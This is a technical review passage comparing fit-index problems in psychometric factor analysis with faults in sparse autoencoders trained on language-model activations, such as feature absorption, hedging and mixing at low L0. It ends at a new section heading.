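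$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\max(\chi^2_M - df_M,\,0)}{df_M\,(N-1)}}, \qquad \text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\max(\chi^2_M - df_M,\,0)}{\max(\chi^2_0 - df_0,\;\chi^2_M - df_M,\,0)}$$

$N$ is the number of people and $M$ stands for the model under test. *Comparative fit indexes in structural models* (1990) introduced the CFI, which compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline (subscript 0) in which no tests correlate. Perfect fit gives an RMSEA of 0 and a CFI of 1.

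In *Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs*, McNeish and Wolf (2023) fit a model with a visual and a verbal factor to a 1939 data set of 301 schoolchildren's scores on six tests. The model has 14 free parameters and the data have 21 variances and covariances, which leaves 7 degrees of freedom, and $\chi^2$ is 16. The RMSEA is therefore $\sqrt{9/(7 \times 300)}$, or 0.065, and the CFI is 0.986.

Neither index measures explained variance. If every test has a loading of 0.4, the factors account for only 16% of each test's variance, but the model fits perfectly as long as it implies the right correlations.

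Early users judged these values by experience. Hu and Bentler (1999), in *Cutoff Criteria for Fit Indexes in Covariance Structure Analysis*, used simulation instead. They generated data from models with three factors and 15 tests, with loadings between 0.70 and 0.80, and fitted both correct models and models that left something out. They looked for cutoffs that would reject about 95% of the wrong models and no more than about 5% of the correct ones. This produced the familiar rules that RMSEA should be below about 0.06 and CFI above about 0.95. A third index, the SRMR, which is roughly the typical difference between an observed and an implied correlation, should be below about 0.08.

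Hu and Bentler presented these cutoffs as approximate, recommended pairing the SRMR with a second index, and warned that the RMSEA rejects too many correct models in small samples. By 2023 their paper had more than 111,000 citations, and according to McNeish and Wolf, researchers were applying the cutoffs as if they worked equally well for every model.

### Different causes with the same correlations

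Suppose exercise affects sleep and sleep affects mood, with correlations of 0.5 and 0.4. If exercise has no other influence on mood, the correlation between exercise and mood is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But the same three correlations would appear if mood affected sleep and sleep affected exercise, or if sleep affected both of the others. The three models are equivalent, which means they fit any data equally well and have the same value on every fit index.

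*The Problem of Equivalent Models in Applications of Covariance Structure Analysis* (MacCallum, Wegener and colleagues, 1993) examined 53 published applications and found that equivalent models existed routinely, often in large numbers. In the three applications it studied in detail, these models could offer meaningful explanations of the data. The original researchers had almost never considered equivalent models.

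The best-known example concerns general intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman explained the positive correlations among mental tests by a single general factor, *g*. With one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on that factor, and some real sets of tests came close to this pattern. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson generated artificial scores by throwing dice and showed that the pattern can arise without a general factor. In the later form of his model, the mind has many small independent elements, and each test draws on a random sample of them.

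Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and one test draws on 500 and another on 200. On average they have 100 in common, so their correlation is about $100/\sqrt{500 \times 200} = 0.32$. A general factor with loadings of $\sqrt{0.5}$ and $\sqrt{0.2}$ gives the same correlation. This works for any pair of tests, because the expected correlation is the product of the square roots of the proportions of elements the two tests draw on. In this model, a high loading on *g* just means that a test draws on many elements.

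Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, found another way to produce the pattern, which they call mutualism. On their account, cognitive processes help each other develop. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. In a simple version with six abilities, the abilities' limits are independent and equally variable. Each ability settles at its own limit plus a tenth of the sum of the other five abilities' levels. Every pair of abilities then correlates at about 0.39. A single factor with loadings of 0.62 fits these correlations perfectly, although nothing in the system corresponds to it.

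An experiment could distinguish the two explanations. In the mutualism example, raising the limit of one ability by one unit eventually raises each of the other abilities by about 0.18. If a general factor is the only link between the abilities, an improvement specific to one of them leaves the others unchanged.

### Models that fit almost anything

Some models fit well because they can fit nearly any data. Kristopher Preacher named this property fitting propensity in 2006. *Fitting Propensities of Item Response Theory Models*, by Aytürk Ergin, follows Preacher in defining it as a model's average ability to fit diverse data patterns, all else being equal. Researchers measure it by drawing random data sets evenly from all possible ones, fitting the model to each, and recording how well it fits. If a model usually fits random data well, a good fit to real data is only weak evidence for it.

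The RMSEA and CFI adjust for a model's flexibility only through its degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of free parameters. Bonifay and Cai (2017), in *On the complexity of item response theory models*, showed that this count can be misleading. They fitted five models of test answers to 1,000 random data sets. Four had the same number of free parameters, and the fifth had one more. An exploratory factor model and a bifactor model, which combines a general factor with several narrower ones, tended strongly to fit any data. Two models that classify people by the skills they have fitted only certain patterns well. The fifth model, in which a single ability determines the chance of a correct answer, hardly fitted any of the random data, despite its extra parameter.

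Two models with the same number of free parameters can differ in how many patterns of data they can fit. *Model Fit Is a Fallible Indicator of Model Quality in Quantitative Psychopathology* (Greene, Eaton et al., 2022) compares a model with one factor and a model with two uncorrelated factors, each affecting its own group of symptoms. Both have 44 degrees of freedom, but the two-factor model requires every correlation between the groups to be zero, while the one-factor model can fit many patterns. On the same survey data, the comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.87 for the one-factor model and 0.78 for the two-factor model. Part of that gap may reflect the one-factor model's greater flexibility, which an index cannot correct for by counting parameters because both models have the same number.

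### When the bifactor model wins

Psychometricians have had a long argument about the fit of the bifactor model. In a bifactor model of school tests, a general ability affects every test directly, and separate verbal and numerical factors account for what remains. These factors are all uncorrelated. The model has two main rivals. The correlated-factors model has no general factor, and its verbal and numerical factors are correlated. In the higher-order model, a general ability affects the tests only through verbal and numerical abilities. Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2019), in *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*, found 56 studies that compared bifactor and correlated-factors models of mental disorders. The bifactor model fit better in 95% of them.

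In 2013 Murray and Johnson suggested that a bifactor model could fit better than a higher-order model even if the bifactor model were wrong. They simulated three data sets of 500 people from a higher-order model based on 21 cognitive tests. The higher-order model was exactly right for the first data set. The other two included small complications that were missing from both fitted models: some tests depended slightly on a second factor (a cross-loading of 0.2), and some pairs of tests had noise terms with correlations of 0.1 or 0.2. The two models had identical values on the main indices for the first data set, but the bifactor model fitted the other two better, even though they also came from the higher-order model.

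Murray and Johnson generated only one data set per condition, so chance may have affected their results. *Are Fit Indices Biased in Favor of Bi-Factor Models* (2015) reports a larger simulation with 1,000 data sets per condition and no complications. When the correlated-factors model was true, it was among the best-fitting models by CFI and RMSEA at least 86% of the time with 200 people, and at least 99% with 800. When the higher-order model was true, the indices often favoured a wrong model. In one condition with 200 people, among the cases where a single model had the best CFI, that model was the bifactor model 46% of the time and the true model only 18%.

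Greene and colleagues then ran a larger test of complications, simulating 11 mental disorders that depended on three correlated factors (distress, fear and externalising problems), with loadings taken from a large American survey. They generated 500 samples in each of 180 conditions, with sample sizes from 500 to 40,000 and at most one complication per condition. For continuous symptom counts with an omitted cross-loading, the average CFI, RMSEA and SRMR never favoured the true correlated-factors model. They favoured the bifactor model in about two-thirds of the comparisons, and the two models tied in the rest.

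Larger samples did not solve the problem. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters heavily, did well in small samples. With an omitted cross-loading of 0.5, it favoured the true correlated-factors model by 10 points at 5,000 people, but favoured the bifactor model by 267 points at 40,000. The larger sample gave clearer evidence that the correlated-factors model was missing something, and the bifactor model could partly compensate for the omission. Both models would have passed the usual cutoffs, with a CFI of 0.997 for the correlated-factors model and 0.999 for the bifactor model.

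When two disorders on the *same* factor had correlated noise, the RMSEA usually identified the right model for continuous data. The bifactor model's advantage therefore depends on whether its extra factor can account for what the simpler model leaves out.

Bader and Moshagen (2022), in *No Probifactor Model Fit Index Bias*, objected that the indices had worked as intended. Once Greene and colleagues had added a complication, both fitted models were wrong, and the indices favoured the one closer to the data. Greene and colleagues accept that the bifactor model was closer but reply that reconstructing data is different from recovering the structure behind them. Both points are right, since the bifactor model was the better choice for someone who only needs to reproduce the correlations but the worse one for someone who wants to know what causes the symptoms.

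### How weak measurement hides errors

Suppose two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, each affects three tests, and a researcher wrongly fits a single factor to all six. If the loadings are 0.4, tests of the same ability have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and tests of different abilities have half that, 0.08. With 200 people, a single correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.07, so the difference of 0.08 that is the evidence for two abilities is easy to miss. If the loadings are 0.9, the correlations are 0.81 and about 0.41, and the two groups of tests are obvious.

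With unlimited data, the one-factor model has an RMSEA of about 0.054 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. The model is wrong in the same way in both cases, but it passes the usual cutoff only in the first. Psychometricians call this the reliability paradox, because a wrong model may appear to fit better when the tests measure the abilities less reliably. McNeish and Wolf quote Miles and Shevlin's advice to "ensure that your measures are unreliable" if you want your model to fit, which was presumably meant as a joke.

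McNeish and Wolf repeated Hu and Bentler's procedure with different loadings and numbers of tests. Each time, they looked for the RMSEA that best separated correct models from models that omitted a cross-loading of 0.5:

| Loading | 3 tests per factor | 5 tests per factor | 7 tests per factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| 0.75 | 0.080 | 0.061 | 0.044 |
| 0.90 | 0.161 | 0.090 | 0.062 |

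The standard cutoff of 0.06 is right for the middle cell, which matches the original design. In another simulation with three factors, 24 tests and 400 people, a quarter of the tests had cross-loadings that the fitted model omitted. The cutoff rejected this model in every sample when the main loadings were 0.80, but in only 2% of samples when they were 0.60.

The paradox affects some indices differently. In the example with two abilities, the CFI is about 0.85 even with loadings of 0.4, so the model would fail on the CFI even though it passes on the RMSEA. This is because the CFI divides the model's misfit by the baseline's, which is also small when the tests hardly correlate. Strong correlations can cause the opposite problem, because they make the baseline fit so badly that a wrong model looks good by comparison. McNeish and Wolf generated eight tests from two factors, fitted a single factor,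 and varied only the loadings on the first of the two factors. With 250 people, the CFI cutoff rejected the wrong model in 93% of samples when those loadings were 0.60 and in 1% when they were 0.90.

### Better ways to use fit

In *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner argue from these results against universal thresholds. McNeish and Wolf propose simulating a cutoff for each model instead. Their software treats the researcher's fitted model as true and generates data from it. It then generates more data from a version with an added error of a chosen kind, such as a cross-loading that the researcher's model lacks. It fits the researcher's model to both datasets, and the cutoff is the value that best separates the two sets of results.

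For the six tests from 1939, this procedure gave cutoffs of 0.073 for the RMSEA, 0.986 for the CFI and 0.036 for the SRMR, for an omitted cross-loading of about 0.44. The model's RMSEA of 0.065 passes the new cutoff, though it narrowly fails the standard one. Its SRMR of 0.043 fails the new cutoff despite comfortably passing the standard one, and its CFI is borderline.

In the simulation where the CFI did badly, the tailored cutoffs rejected at least 96% of wrong models and at most 3% of correct ones. But how well they work depends on which error they are set to detect. The early versions also covered few types of model. McNeish and Wolf (2024) tried to remove this limitation in *Direct Discrepancy Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Arbitrary Covariance Structure Models*.

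Flexibility needs a different remedy. Bonifay and Cai evaluated their models by the principle of minimum description length, under which a model pays for all the data it could have fitted. One version of the score, for data $x$ and a model with best-fitting parameters $\hat\theta$, is

$$-\log p\big(x \mid \hat\theta(x)\big) + \log \int p\big(y \mid \hat\theta(y)\big)\,dy$$

The first term falls as the model fits the actual data better. The second adds up the model's best fit to every possible data set $y$, so it is large for a model that fits them all well. The integral is often hard to compute, which is one reason to approximate it with random data sets. The penalty cannot distinguish equivalent models, because they fit every data set equally well.

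Researchers can also look at where a model fits badly instead of at one overall fit score. Take three verbal tests, 1 to 3, and a numerical test, 4. If each test depends on only one ability and the noise terms are independent, the correlations must satisfy $r_{13}r_{24} = r_{23}r_{14}$, whatever the loadings are. If test 1 also depends on numerical ability, the equality fails, but similar equalities still hold for sets of tests that leave test 1 out. Yang, Spirtes and colleagues (2017), in *Finding Pure Sub-Models for Improved Differentiation of Bi-Factor and Second-Order Models*, use such constraints to find tests without extra connections. When they compare the bifactor and higher-order models on those tests alone, the standard indices distinguish the two models much more reliably.

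Another check is whether a factor stays much the same when the set of measures changes slightly. Greene and colleagues describe a test by Watts and colleagues, who fitted bifactor models to 15 measures of mental disorder and left a different one out of the general factor each time. The resulting general factors should have been nearly identical, but their correlations ranged from −0.9 to 0.9, which a good fit index would not have revealed.

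Fit still matters with all of these remedies. If a model's implied correlations are far from the observed ones, something in the model is wrong, though the error may not matter. Reise, Scheines and colleagues (2013), in *Multidimensionality and Structural Coefficient Bias in Structural Equation Modeling*, found that one-factor models routinely failed CFI and SRMR checks even when using a single factor caused little error in its estimated relations with other variables. Good fit is therefore necessary for a whole model to be correct, but a factor can be useful even in a model that fits poorly.

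### Which problems dictionaries share

Equivalent models are as much of a problem for SAEs as for factor analysis. Thomson's example is especially relevant, because a latent that reconstructs activations well may summarise many small variables that the network uses separately. Researchers who study networks have the advantage that they can read all the weights and change any activation, while psychologists can seldom manipulate one ability without affecting others.

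Fitting propensity may be a bigger problem for SAEs. The SAEs with 73,728 latents that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B have about 340 million weights. L0 limits how many latents can fire on one input, but it does not penalise the size of the dictionary or the freedom to use different latents for different inputs. Comparing SAEs of the same size and L0 only partly solves this, because two architectures with the same number of weights can differ in flexibility, as Bonifay and Cai's models did.

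The bifactor results are a warning for SAEs, but the details do not transfer because SAEs have no fixed general factor. No SAE describes a network's activations exactly, if only because some features may not be single directions. Comparing reconstruction scores therefore usually means comparing wrong models, and one may score better because it absorbs more of the structure that both leave out. More training data will not necessarily help, as the reversal of the BIC showed. The next question is whether the SAE's own loss favours wrong features in this way, even when every true feature is a single direction.

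The reliability paradox does not carry over to SAEs in its original form. Noise shrinks correlations and can make a wrong factor model appear to fit better, but it lowers an SAE's explained variance because the SAE has to reconstruct the activations. However, an SAE can still miss a weak feature with little effect on its score. If a true feature accounts for 0.1% of the variance, an SAE that misses it might score 0.709 instead of 0.710, whether or not the network depends on that feature.

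Fixed cutoffs are also less of a problem here, because SAE researchers usually compare scores with one another instead of with a threshold. But they still don't know what the true features would score. McNeish and Wolf's approach suggests a way to estimate this, by generating data from known features that resemble the real ones and scoring both right and wrong dictionaries on it.

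## How the training objective rewards wrong features

Even when every true feature is a single direction, a wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the true one. More data and better optimisation cannot fix this, because the dictionary with the lowest loss is wrong. The problem can arise when one feature occurs only alongside another, when too few latents are allowed to fire on each input, or when the dictionary has too few latents.

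### Absorption

Suppose feature A occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with feature B on another 10%, and B never occurs without A. For example, A could be "starts with S" and B the word "short". Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular unit vectors. The true dictionary has a latent for A, which fires on 30% of inputs, and one for B, which fires on 10%.

Now replace the B latent with one that points along the sum of the two directions, and let the A latent fire only when B is absent. The reconstruction is still perfect, but a single latent now does the work of two whenever B is present:

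| | True dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| A alone (20% of inputs) | A latent at 1 | A latent at 1 |
| A and B (10% of inputs) | A latent at 1, B latent at 1 | "A plus B" latent at 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| L1 cost | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The combined latent needs a strength of only 1.41, not 2, because two perpendicular arrows of length 1 sum to one of length √2. The absorbing dictionary therefore has a lower L0 and a lower L1 penalty, and it reconstructs the input equally well. Its A latent looks like a detector for A but fails to fire on a third of A's occurrences.

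Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this fault absorption and proved that it lowers the loss. Their proof moves a fraction δ of A's direction into the B latent and weakens the A latent by the same fraction whenever B is present. The reconstruction stays perfect for every δ, while the L1 penalty falls steadily as δ grows. Training can therefore move all the way from the true dictionary to full absorption while steadily lowering the loss. The proof lets decoder directions grow longer, which would reduce the L1 penalty in the example to 0.30, but the penalty also falls steadily if every direction keeps length 1.

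A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but its training objective also rewards absorption. If only one latent may fire in the example, the true dictionary has to leave out A or B on inputs that contain both, which gives an average squared error of 0.1, while the absorbing dictionary still has no error. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) states more generally that both the L1 penalty and TopK favour absorption over separate latents when the reconstruction is equally good.

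In a simulation with four features and four latents, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered every feature perfectly if the features occurred independently. When they made feature B occur only with feature A, the SAE absorbed A into the latent for B, so the latent for A didn't fire when both were present. Looser hierarchies produced partial absorption. When 5% of B's occurrences came without A, the latent for A fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features.

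### Absorption in a language model

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, but identifying a word's first letter comes close to a task with known features, since every word has a definite first letter. Chanin and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B name the first letters of words and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations) for each letter. They then looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs from Google DeepMind.

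One latent appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although a probe for the same property classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

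To find out whether the model relied on this component, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the right letter fell. On "short", zeroing the latent for that word had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the SAE had put in the "short" latent.

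Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider SAEs and at lower L0. The measured rate is probably too low, because the metric counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has a dominant effect. But spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, so concepts that only tend to occur together may be less affected.

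### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The most common feature occurred on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%. The features had random correlations with one another, and an average of 11 were present at once. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents, the same as the number of features. They also built an SAE by hand from the true feature directions to measure the score of a correct solution.

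Training at an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE's latents were mixtures of several features, yet its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. When eleven features are present and only five latents can fire, the true dictionary has to leave some features out. Mixing into each latent a little of the features that usually accompany its own reduces the error by partly reconstructing the missing ones.

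At every L0 below 11 in this experiment, the usual plot would have led researchers to reject the true dictionary. The comparison is unfair in one sense, since nobody would choose to run that dictionary with five latents, and at its proper L0 it reconstructs the activations almost perfectly. But researchers do compare methods at low L0.

The paper also proves that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum if L0 is too low, so training moves away from it even when it starts there. The proof tilts the latent for one feature, $f_i$, slightly towards another, $f_j$:

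$$l_i = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Suppose both features have strength 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. On inputs where both are present but only latent $i$ can fire, the tilt cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.80. On inputs where only $f_i$ is present, it raises the error from 0 to 0.01. The reduction is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the increase to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error if the first kind of input occurs.

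A smaller experiment, with five features and a true L0 of 2, confirmed the drift. The SAE started at the exact solution, with its L0 set to 1.8. Four latents picked up a component of the feature that correlated with theirs, and this component was negative when the correlation was negative. The paper illustrates this with a latent for French poetry that contains a negative Harry Potter component, because the two topics rarely occur together.

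The proof requires only that two features sometimes occur together, but in the experiments the mixing disappeared when their occurrences were uncorrelated. A likely reason for this discrepancy is that the proof leaves out the SAE's biases. A bias can supply a missing feature's average contribution, so the latents need to carry only the part that varies with other features.

An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, because the spare latents allow many equally good reconstructions, but it did less damage than one that is too low. Many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, while every latent was affected at 5. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training recovered the true features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

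### Estimating the right L0

Since nobody can count the true features in a language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions should overlap. The proxy is the average size of the cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions $d_i$:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

In the model with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the features were represented in only 40 dimensions, which made the true directions themselves overlap.

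They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B at many values of L0. At layer 12, the minimum was at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250–300 for JumpReLU SAEs. At layer 5, the curve rose steeply below about 200 but was nearly flat over a wide range above it. As a check, they used small groups of latents to predict labelled concepts in more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked near the L0 where the curve began to rise steeply. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which is too low by this estimate.

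The evidence against a very low L0 is stronger than the evidence for any exact value, and the paper recommends the proxy, $c_{\text{dec}}$, mainly for ruling out bad settings. The proxy also treats overlap as a sign of mixing, but a network may give related features overlapping directions. If it does, the dictionary with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ may not be the most faithful. A single L0 also may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, the SAEs on layer 12 showed signs that some latents had become purer while others had begun to mix.

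### Hedging

If the SAE has only one latent for features A and B from the earlier example, and that latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, the average squared error is lowest when the latent is tilted 22.5 degrees from A towards B. The average error is then 0.059. Pointing the latent directly at A would give an average of 0.1, from an error of 1 on the 10% of inputs that contain B. The tilted latent reconstructs A imperfectly when A is alone, but it captures part of B when both are present.

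*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes hedging as a separate problem from absorption, which sparsity causes. Hedging comes from reconstruction error, and a stronger L1 penalty does not prevent it when B occurs only with A, because the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as before and so is no less sparse. If B can also occur without A, tilting makes the latent fire more often, so a strong penalty can prevent it. But a strong penalty cannot prevent negative mixing between features that tend to exclude each other.

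To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and an unmodified copy. If the old latents had been carrying parts of the features that the new ones now represent, the old directions should shift along the new ones. They subtracted the shift that random directions would show. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they found hedging at every SAE size they tried, from 128 latents to 65,536, and it was much worse at 4,096 and below.

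In one case, a single added latent came to respond to style sheets in web page code. The existing latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly to link style sheets. Hedging should be strongest between features related in this way.

Dictionary size therefore has no obviously safe setting, because a narrow SAE hedges and a wide one has more specific latents that can absorb general ones. Correlation alone is harmless if the SAE has one latent per feature and the right L0. In the toy experiments, SAEs of the right width learned correlated features correctly.

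### What an optimal dictionary has to look like

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives these faults from one set of conditions. Any solution that minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty must meet them, given that every direction has length 1 and no encoder limits the codes. The derivation does not assume that the data come from true features.

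As a result, no latent in an optimal solution fires only when another latent does. Suppose a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does. Weakening the dog latent on every labrador, and letting the labrador latent supply the missing part of the dog direction, would then reduce total activity without changing the reconstruction. If the labrador latent also fired on some inputs without the dog latent, keeping the reconstruction unchanged would require a negative dog activation on those inputs, which the method does not allow.

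For two latents $p$ and $c$ that are sometimes both off, the condition comes down to

$$1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \frac{\max\{z_c : z_p = 0\}}{\mathbb{E}[z_c]}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between their directions. The right-hand side compares the strongest firing of $c$ while $p$ is off with the average of $c$ over all inputs. If $c$ never fires without $p$, this ratio is zero, and the condition holds only if the two directions are identical. If the latents never fire together, the ratio is large for any rare feature and the condition is easy to meet.

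An optimal dictionary can therefore represent a hierarchy only as mutually exclusive categories. It can replace the dog latent with one latent for each breed (feature splitting), or keep a dog latent that fires only on breeds without their own latent (absorption). On this account, absorption is a form of splitting in which one latent covers the remaining breeds. A related condition on the reconstruction error explains hedging. If the dictionary has a dog latent but no labrador latent, the optimal dog latent must contain some of the labrador direction.

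The same theory predicts that splitting will continue as the dictionary grows. Two perpendicular latents, each at strength 1, have a total L1 penalty of 2, while one latent along their sum has a penalty of 1.41. If there are latents to spare, the training objective is therefore lower with a single latent for "red triangle" than with separate latents for "red" and "triangle", even if colours and shapes occur independently. In the limit, each direction from the SAE's bias to a data point gets its own latent. The dictionary is then close to a list of the data, which Gao and colleagues described as the extreme case of a large SAE.

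Dense variables cause another distortion. If a quantity varies along one line and is at its minimum less than half the time, the optimal code splits it into two latents with opposite directions, one for values above the middle and one for values below. Researchers have found such pairs in SAEs trained on Gemma 2. Someone who labelled the two latents separately would count one variable as two concepts.

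Dorrell tested the conditions on an SAE trained on the eighth block of GPT-2. On the kind of web text used for training, none of the 14 million pairs among 3,700 active latents violated them. Dorrell also found no violations on English Wikipedia, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. In French text, for example, a latent that marks French loan words in English fired almost everywhere, including every time a grammatical latent fired. Violations also increased when Dorrell applied the SAE to layers further from the eighth.

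Passing this test shows that training worked, not that the latents are faithful. The absence of nested latents in an SAE is also not evidence that the network lacks nested concepts, because the objective would have removed those latents anyway. Violations are a useful warning that the SAE does not fit the data. The test is limited because its conditions are necessary but not sufficient, they describe ideal dictionary learning rather than a particular encoder, and Dorrell checked only pairs and samples of latents.

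### Right directions with wrong firing

The two latents in the first example's absorbing dictionary are wrong in different ways. The A latent has exactly the right direction but misses a third of A's occurrences, so its F1 score is 0.8. The other latent fires exactly when B is present, but its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with B's. Finding both errors requires checking both the latents' directions and when they fire.

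*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) shows more generally that recovering a feature's direction does not imply recovering its firing pattern, or the reverse. The two coincide only under special conditions, such as when a single feature dominates each input. The paper also finds that the objective can cause merging and splitting even with unlimited data, and that absorption arises in sequence, because the latents chosen first change what remains to be explained.

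Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured how often a latent with the right direction fails to fire for its feature. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of recovered features had a matching latent that never fired when the feature was present, so the feature had no causal effect through that latent. In a deliberately poor SAE, the share was as high as 77%.

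### The geometry each encoder assumes

The choice of encoder restricts the firing patterns further. Dorrell credits Hindupur and colleagues with showing in 2025 that an SAE's architecture, such as TopK or JumpReLU, determines which concepts it can extract. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries passes a threshold, so all the inputs on which it fires lie on one side of a flat boundary. These encoders therefore suit concepts that such a boundary can separate from everything else.

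A TopK latent fires when its value is among the $k$ largest, so whether it fires also depends on the other latents' values. If the encoder has no bias of its own, doubling an activation's distance from the SAE's centre doubles every value, so the same latents fire. Such a TopK SAE can therefore distinguish concepts only by direction and cannot use different latents for strong and weak versions of the same direction. A JumpReLU SAE can have a latent that fires only on the strong version. Neither can isolate a middle range, such as "lukewarm" on a line from cold to hot.

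SAEs also treat each position in a text separately, although a topic or a speaker usually persists over many words. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that this mismatch can itself produce feature splitting.

### Signs of each fault in a trained SAE

Comparing an SAE's encoder and decoder often shows whether it has absorption or hedging. In absorption, the general latent's decoder direction stays clean, but its encoder gains a negative component of the specific feature, which switches the latent off when that feature is present. In hedging, the latent's encoder and decoder both mix in the same components of other features.

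| Fault | More likely when | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | The dictionary is wide and L0 is low | A latent with a clear meaning is silent on particular inputs, where a more specific latent fires and carries its direction |
| Splitting | The dictionary is wide | Several latents each cover part of a concept, and using them together predicts it much better than any one does |
| Mixing from low L0 | L0 is below the number of features present | Nearly all latents respond weakly to unrelated inputs, and decoder directions overlap less after retraining at a higher L0 |
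| Hedging | The dictionary is narrow | Old decoder directions shift along the new ones when someone adds latents |
| Opposed pairs | A variable is active on most inputs | Two frequently active latents point in opposite directions |

Some of these signs do not always indicate a wrong feature. A latent may not fire on "short" because the network represents that word differently, and separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L may be more useful than one for both. The ablation test on "short" ruled out the first explanation. Most latents have no labelled concept to test against, so gaps in their firing are easy to miss, and looking only at the inputs on which a latent fires most strongly will not reveal them.

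### Whether better tuning is enough

Better tuning can fix some of these faults. With the right L0 and number of latents, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs recovered every feature despite the correlations, and their JumpReLU SAEs settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalties. But tuning does not fix the absorption example, where the true dictionary has the correct size and L0 and still scores worse on the training objective than the dictionary with absorption.

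Hierarchies therefore need a different objective, and the best-known candidate is the Matryoshka SAE. Its smallest portion has to reconstruct the activation without the specific latents, so a gap in a general latent raises the loss. But each small portion acts as a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds it, so the two errors can offset each other. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, giving the inner portion a quarter of the usual weight almost cancelled the errors. On Gemma-2-2B, reducing the weight by a quarter at each step inwards improved several benchmarks over both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka SAE. However, no single weight can balance the errors in every latent, because features differ in how often they occur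 together.

*HiPACE* (2026) identifies another problem with the nested design. Suppose the smallest portion fixes one latent on the general feature's direction. Each time a specific latent fires, it then adds the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ to the loss and removes an error of $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of what the specific feature adds. The solution with the lowest loss therefore leaves out any specific feature with $\alpha^2$ below $\lambda$, however important it may be to the network.

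Other proposals change what the loss measures. *C$^{2}$R* adds a term that encourages each latent to fire consistently across the inputs in a batch, because a penalty applied to one input at a time cannot detect when a general latent fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Cui and colleagues reweight the reconstruction error to favour parts of the activation that reflect single features. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, address latents that never fire. They penalise established latents less and add a penalty on squared activity, which makes the codes more stable. On artificial data whose true directions overlapped heavily, about 41% of their method's latents never fired, compared with more than 95% for TopK. The comparison disadvantaged TopK, because they trained every model without the usual methods for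 reviving dead latents.

The remedies reduce particular faults, but choosing their settings requires facts that researchers lack, such as how many true features exist, how many are present at once and which ones form hierarchies. Researchers can't get these facts from the reconstruction score, because several of the faults improve it. Tuning for better reconstruction at a fixed L0 may therefore make a dictionary less faithful.

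Training can also fail in ways that this theory does not predict. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data, some with nested features. Reconstruction error was close to the lowest possible, but in every condition, fewer than 4% of the true features on average had a matching latent. The merging that the theory predicts for nested features never appeared, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. The SAEs spread each input over about ten times too many latents. Raising the L1 penalty helped at first, but at the highest setting the latents fired more weakly and even more often. An SAE that fixes L0 directly would avoid this last problem.

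## Known-answer tests of factor analysis
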